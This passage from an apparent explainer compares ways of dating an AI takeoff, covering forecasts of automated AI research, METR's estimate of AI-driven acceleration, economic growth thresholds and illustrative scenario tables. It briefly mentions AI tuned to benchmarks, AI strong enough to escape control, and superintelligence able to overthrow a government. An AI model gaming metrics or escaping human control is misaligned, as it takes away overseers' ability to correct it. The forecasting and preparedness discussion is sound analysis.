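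AI research involves deciding what to try as well as programming, so the group has a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research. After that comes the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the group's forecasters all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that the Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If it does, going from an automated coder to automated white-collar work will have taken about a year at most. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

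METR's November assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the new forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had previously put his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher at about 2030. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes a passage in which METR confidently rules out faster growth in training computing power as the cause and guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI.

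If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, a little short of the sustained doubling Anthropic uses as its threshold. At the low and high ends of METR's range, that figure would be 1.24 or 2.6. Anthropic could therefore be well below its threshold or already past it.

This part of the disagreement is about facts. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026) doubts that the apparent acceleration is real. Other possible explanations include a one-time jump, tests that have become too easy, and companies tuning their systems to the metrics. The post also argues that gains limited to mathematics and coding may have little effect on society, and that AI has made little progress in most other jobs.

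The post also points out that the total pay of programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. But total pay would rise only if demand for software grew faster than productivity. If programmers became twice as productive and customers bought only 1.5 times as much software, companies would need a quarter fewer programmers. Flat pay is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't making programmers more productive.

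### Starting points in the economy

In a February 2025 interview, Patel's *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive called AI companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking." "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said. He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. He meant this as a test of whether AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, though the world economy grew far more slowly than 10% then.

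Nadella's benchmark of 10% annual growth would be a late marker for the start of a takeoff, since Davidson's impact takeoff starts at 5% growth and ends at 20%. But an economy growing by 10% a year takes more than seven years to double, so growth could stay at that rate for decades without meeting Christiano's condition.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, a takeoff in capabilities is well under way, but Nadella's 10% won't arrive before the late 2030s. Whether an impact takeoff has started in those economies would depend on whether growth is nearer 4% or 5%, though even 4% would be a huge change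 for a country used to 2%.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI soon but think it will take much longer to transform the real world. She finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" too slippery to mark the start and end of a takeoff, and proposes looking at physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields.

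For example, if batteries have been improving by 5% a year, a 28% improvement in one year would be about five years of progress. This measure would respond sooner than GDP, because a laboratory can show that a battery works before factories make it in large numbers. But researchers would have to choose which technologies to count and how to average them.

### The definitions side by side

The table compares the main starting points as of late November 2026. An asterisk marks a judgement rather than a published finding. The table leaves out the view that takeoff began decades or even thousands of years ago, since recent AI can't change that answer.

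| Quantity | Threshold | Met? | Date implied | When data could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's boost to people's work (Altman) | none | yes, in his view | by June 2025 | never, without a threshold* |
| General ability of AI (Bostrom) | human level | no* | none yet | once experts agree on a test* |
| Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate (Davidson) | 20%, weighted by pay | unclear* | perhaps 2025–2028* | unknown, as no regular data exist |
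| Programming at a leading AI company (automated coder) | all of it | no* | 2027 or earlier, if the AI Futures Project is right | within months, if outsiders can check* |
| Pace of AI progress (Anthropic) | sustained doubling due to AI | borderline* | late 2025, if at all* | after more months of company data* |
| American labour productivity | lasting rise caused by AI | unclear* | 2020 to 2025, depending on who is counting* | at least two years after the rise* |
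| Twelve economic indicators (Takeoff Tracker) | decisive evidence overall | no | none yet | at any update |
| Output growth (Davidson) | 5% a year | no | none yet | the following year, or five years later for a five-year average |
| World growth (Nadella) | 10% a year | no | none yet | the following year |
| World output (Christiano) | doubles in four years before it doubles in one | no | none yet | probably not before 2030* |

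No threshold that outsiders can check with public data has clearly been met. People who say that takeoff has begun rely on a criterion with no numerical threshold, on an AI company's internal records, or on a rise in productivity that may have other causes. They may still be right, since AI could be transforming research long before it transforms economic output, but their evidence is harder to verify.

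### One history, three lengths

Suppose AI improves steadily and the transformation is complete in 2032, when world output doubles in a single year. The growth rates in this table are invented.

| Year | Growth in world output |
|---|---|
| 2022–2027 | 3% a year |
| 2028 | 4% |
| 2029 | 6% |
| 2030 | 12% |
| 2031 | 30% |
| 2032 | 100% |

People who agree on every event in a takeoff that ended in 2032 could still disagree about how long it lasted. Someone who dates the start to ChatGPT's release in 2022 would say ten years. Someone who dates it to 2026, when AI began to speed up AI research, would say six. Someone who uses Nadella's benchmark would date it to 2030 and say two.

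About two-thirds of the growth from 2022 to 2032 happens in the final year. This fits either a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on the starting point, so each side can claim to have been right. An observer who starts from 2022 could call it a slow takeoff with a fast ending, as people who expected a slow takeoff had always predicted. Another could treat the years before 2032 as only a prelude and call the takeoff fast.

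Christiano's rule would settle this argument by classifying the takeoff as fast, which may not be what the first observer expects. Output grows by 61% in the four years before 2032, short of the doubling the rule requires for a slow takeoff. The takeoff is therefore fast even though growth had been rising for four years and AI had been improving for ten.

People also disagree about when takeoff will end. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. These dates imply that takeoff will last 5, 18 or 8 years if it began in 2022, and 1, 14 or 4 years if it began in 2026.

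Some of this gap comes from using different end points, but Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how likely the same event is. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

### Why short timelines favour a fast takeoff

Under Christiano's rule, takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The sooner the one-year doubling comes, the less time there is for the four-year doubling. The table shows how fast the world economy would have to grow for takeoff to count as slow, assuming growth of about 3% in 2024 and using the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026.

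| First one-year doubling starts at the beginning of | Growth required before then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | about 80% in 2027 |
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

For later dates, the required growth rate is still 19% a year, but economies have more time to build up to it. If the first one-year doubling starts in 2028, a slow takeoff would be practically impossible, because output would have to grow by 80% next year.

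Even if technology progresses equally smoothly, takeoff could be fast or slow by Christiano's rule depending on when superintelligence arrives. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic triples every year, it will reach about 1% of today's world output in two years and about 9% in four. If superintelligence arrived in two years, AI would still be a very small part of the economy, so takeoff would probably be fast. If it arrived in ten years, AI could already have transformed the economy, even if revenue grew more slowly.

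When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds, Kokotajlo commented that Christiano mostly took this conflict as a reason to doubt short timelines, while he himself took it as a reason to doubt a slow takeoff. Christiano's timelines have since become very short. In November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If such a superintelligence appeared and then made output double within a year or so, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast under Christiano's own rule.

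### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Finance ministries and central banks mainly need to know whether incomes, tax revenue and employment are changing, so output and productivity suit them better than anything measured inside an AI company. They should also want evidence that a rise will last, because a government that budgets for faster growth has to borrow more if the rise proves temporary. But Christiano's threshold is far too high for them, since a lasting rise in American growth from 2% to 3% would change the budget greatly and still be far too slow to double output in four years. Ministers responsible for jobs may need to act even earlier, since hiring can change before output does.

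For safety preparation, recognizing a takeoff too late can be much worse than declaring one that hasn't begun. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if a dangerous takeoff were under way. It is worth taking if the chance of such a takeoff is above 1%, so someone can have good reason to prepare without believing that takeoff has begun.

The pace of AI research and the automated coder are the most useful markers for this purpose, because they could change before AI becomes powerful enough to escape control. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He sees a 50% chance of disaster if they go as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Such a pause would be of little use if companies waited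 for growth to reach 10% before starting it. Kokotajlo's five conditions are also relevant because they concern how much warning people get, but they don't provide a date.

Settling a forecast requires a number, a deadline and a source that both sides accept. Christiano's rule has a number but no deadline, and a bettor who expected a fast takeoff might not be alive to collect. The automated coder is a poor choice unless the companies agree in advance to let outsiders judge it. Nadella's benchmark works better because the two sides could bet on whether the IMF will report world growth of at least 10% for any year up to 2032. They would still have to agree on how to convert currencies, which data revisions to accept, and whether a rebound from a pandemic or a war counts. The result would show whether growth had become extraordinary by 2032, but not when AI began to cause it.
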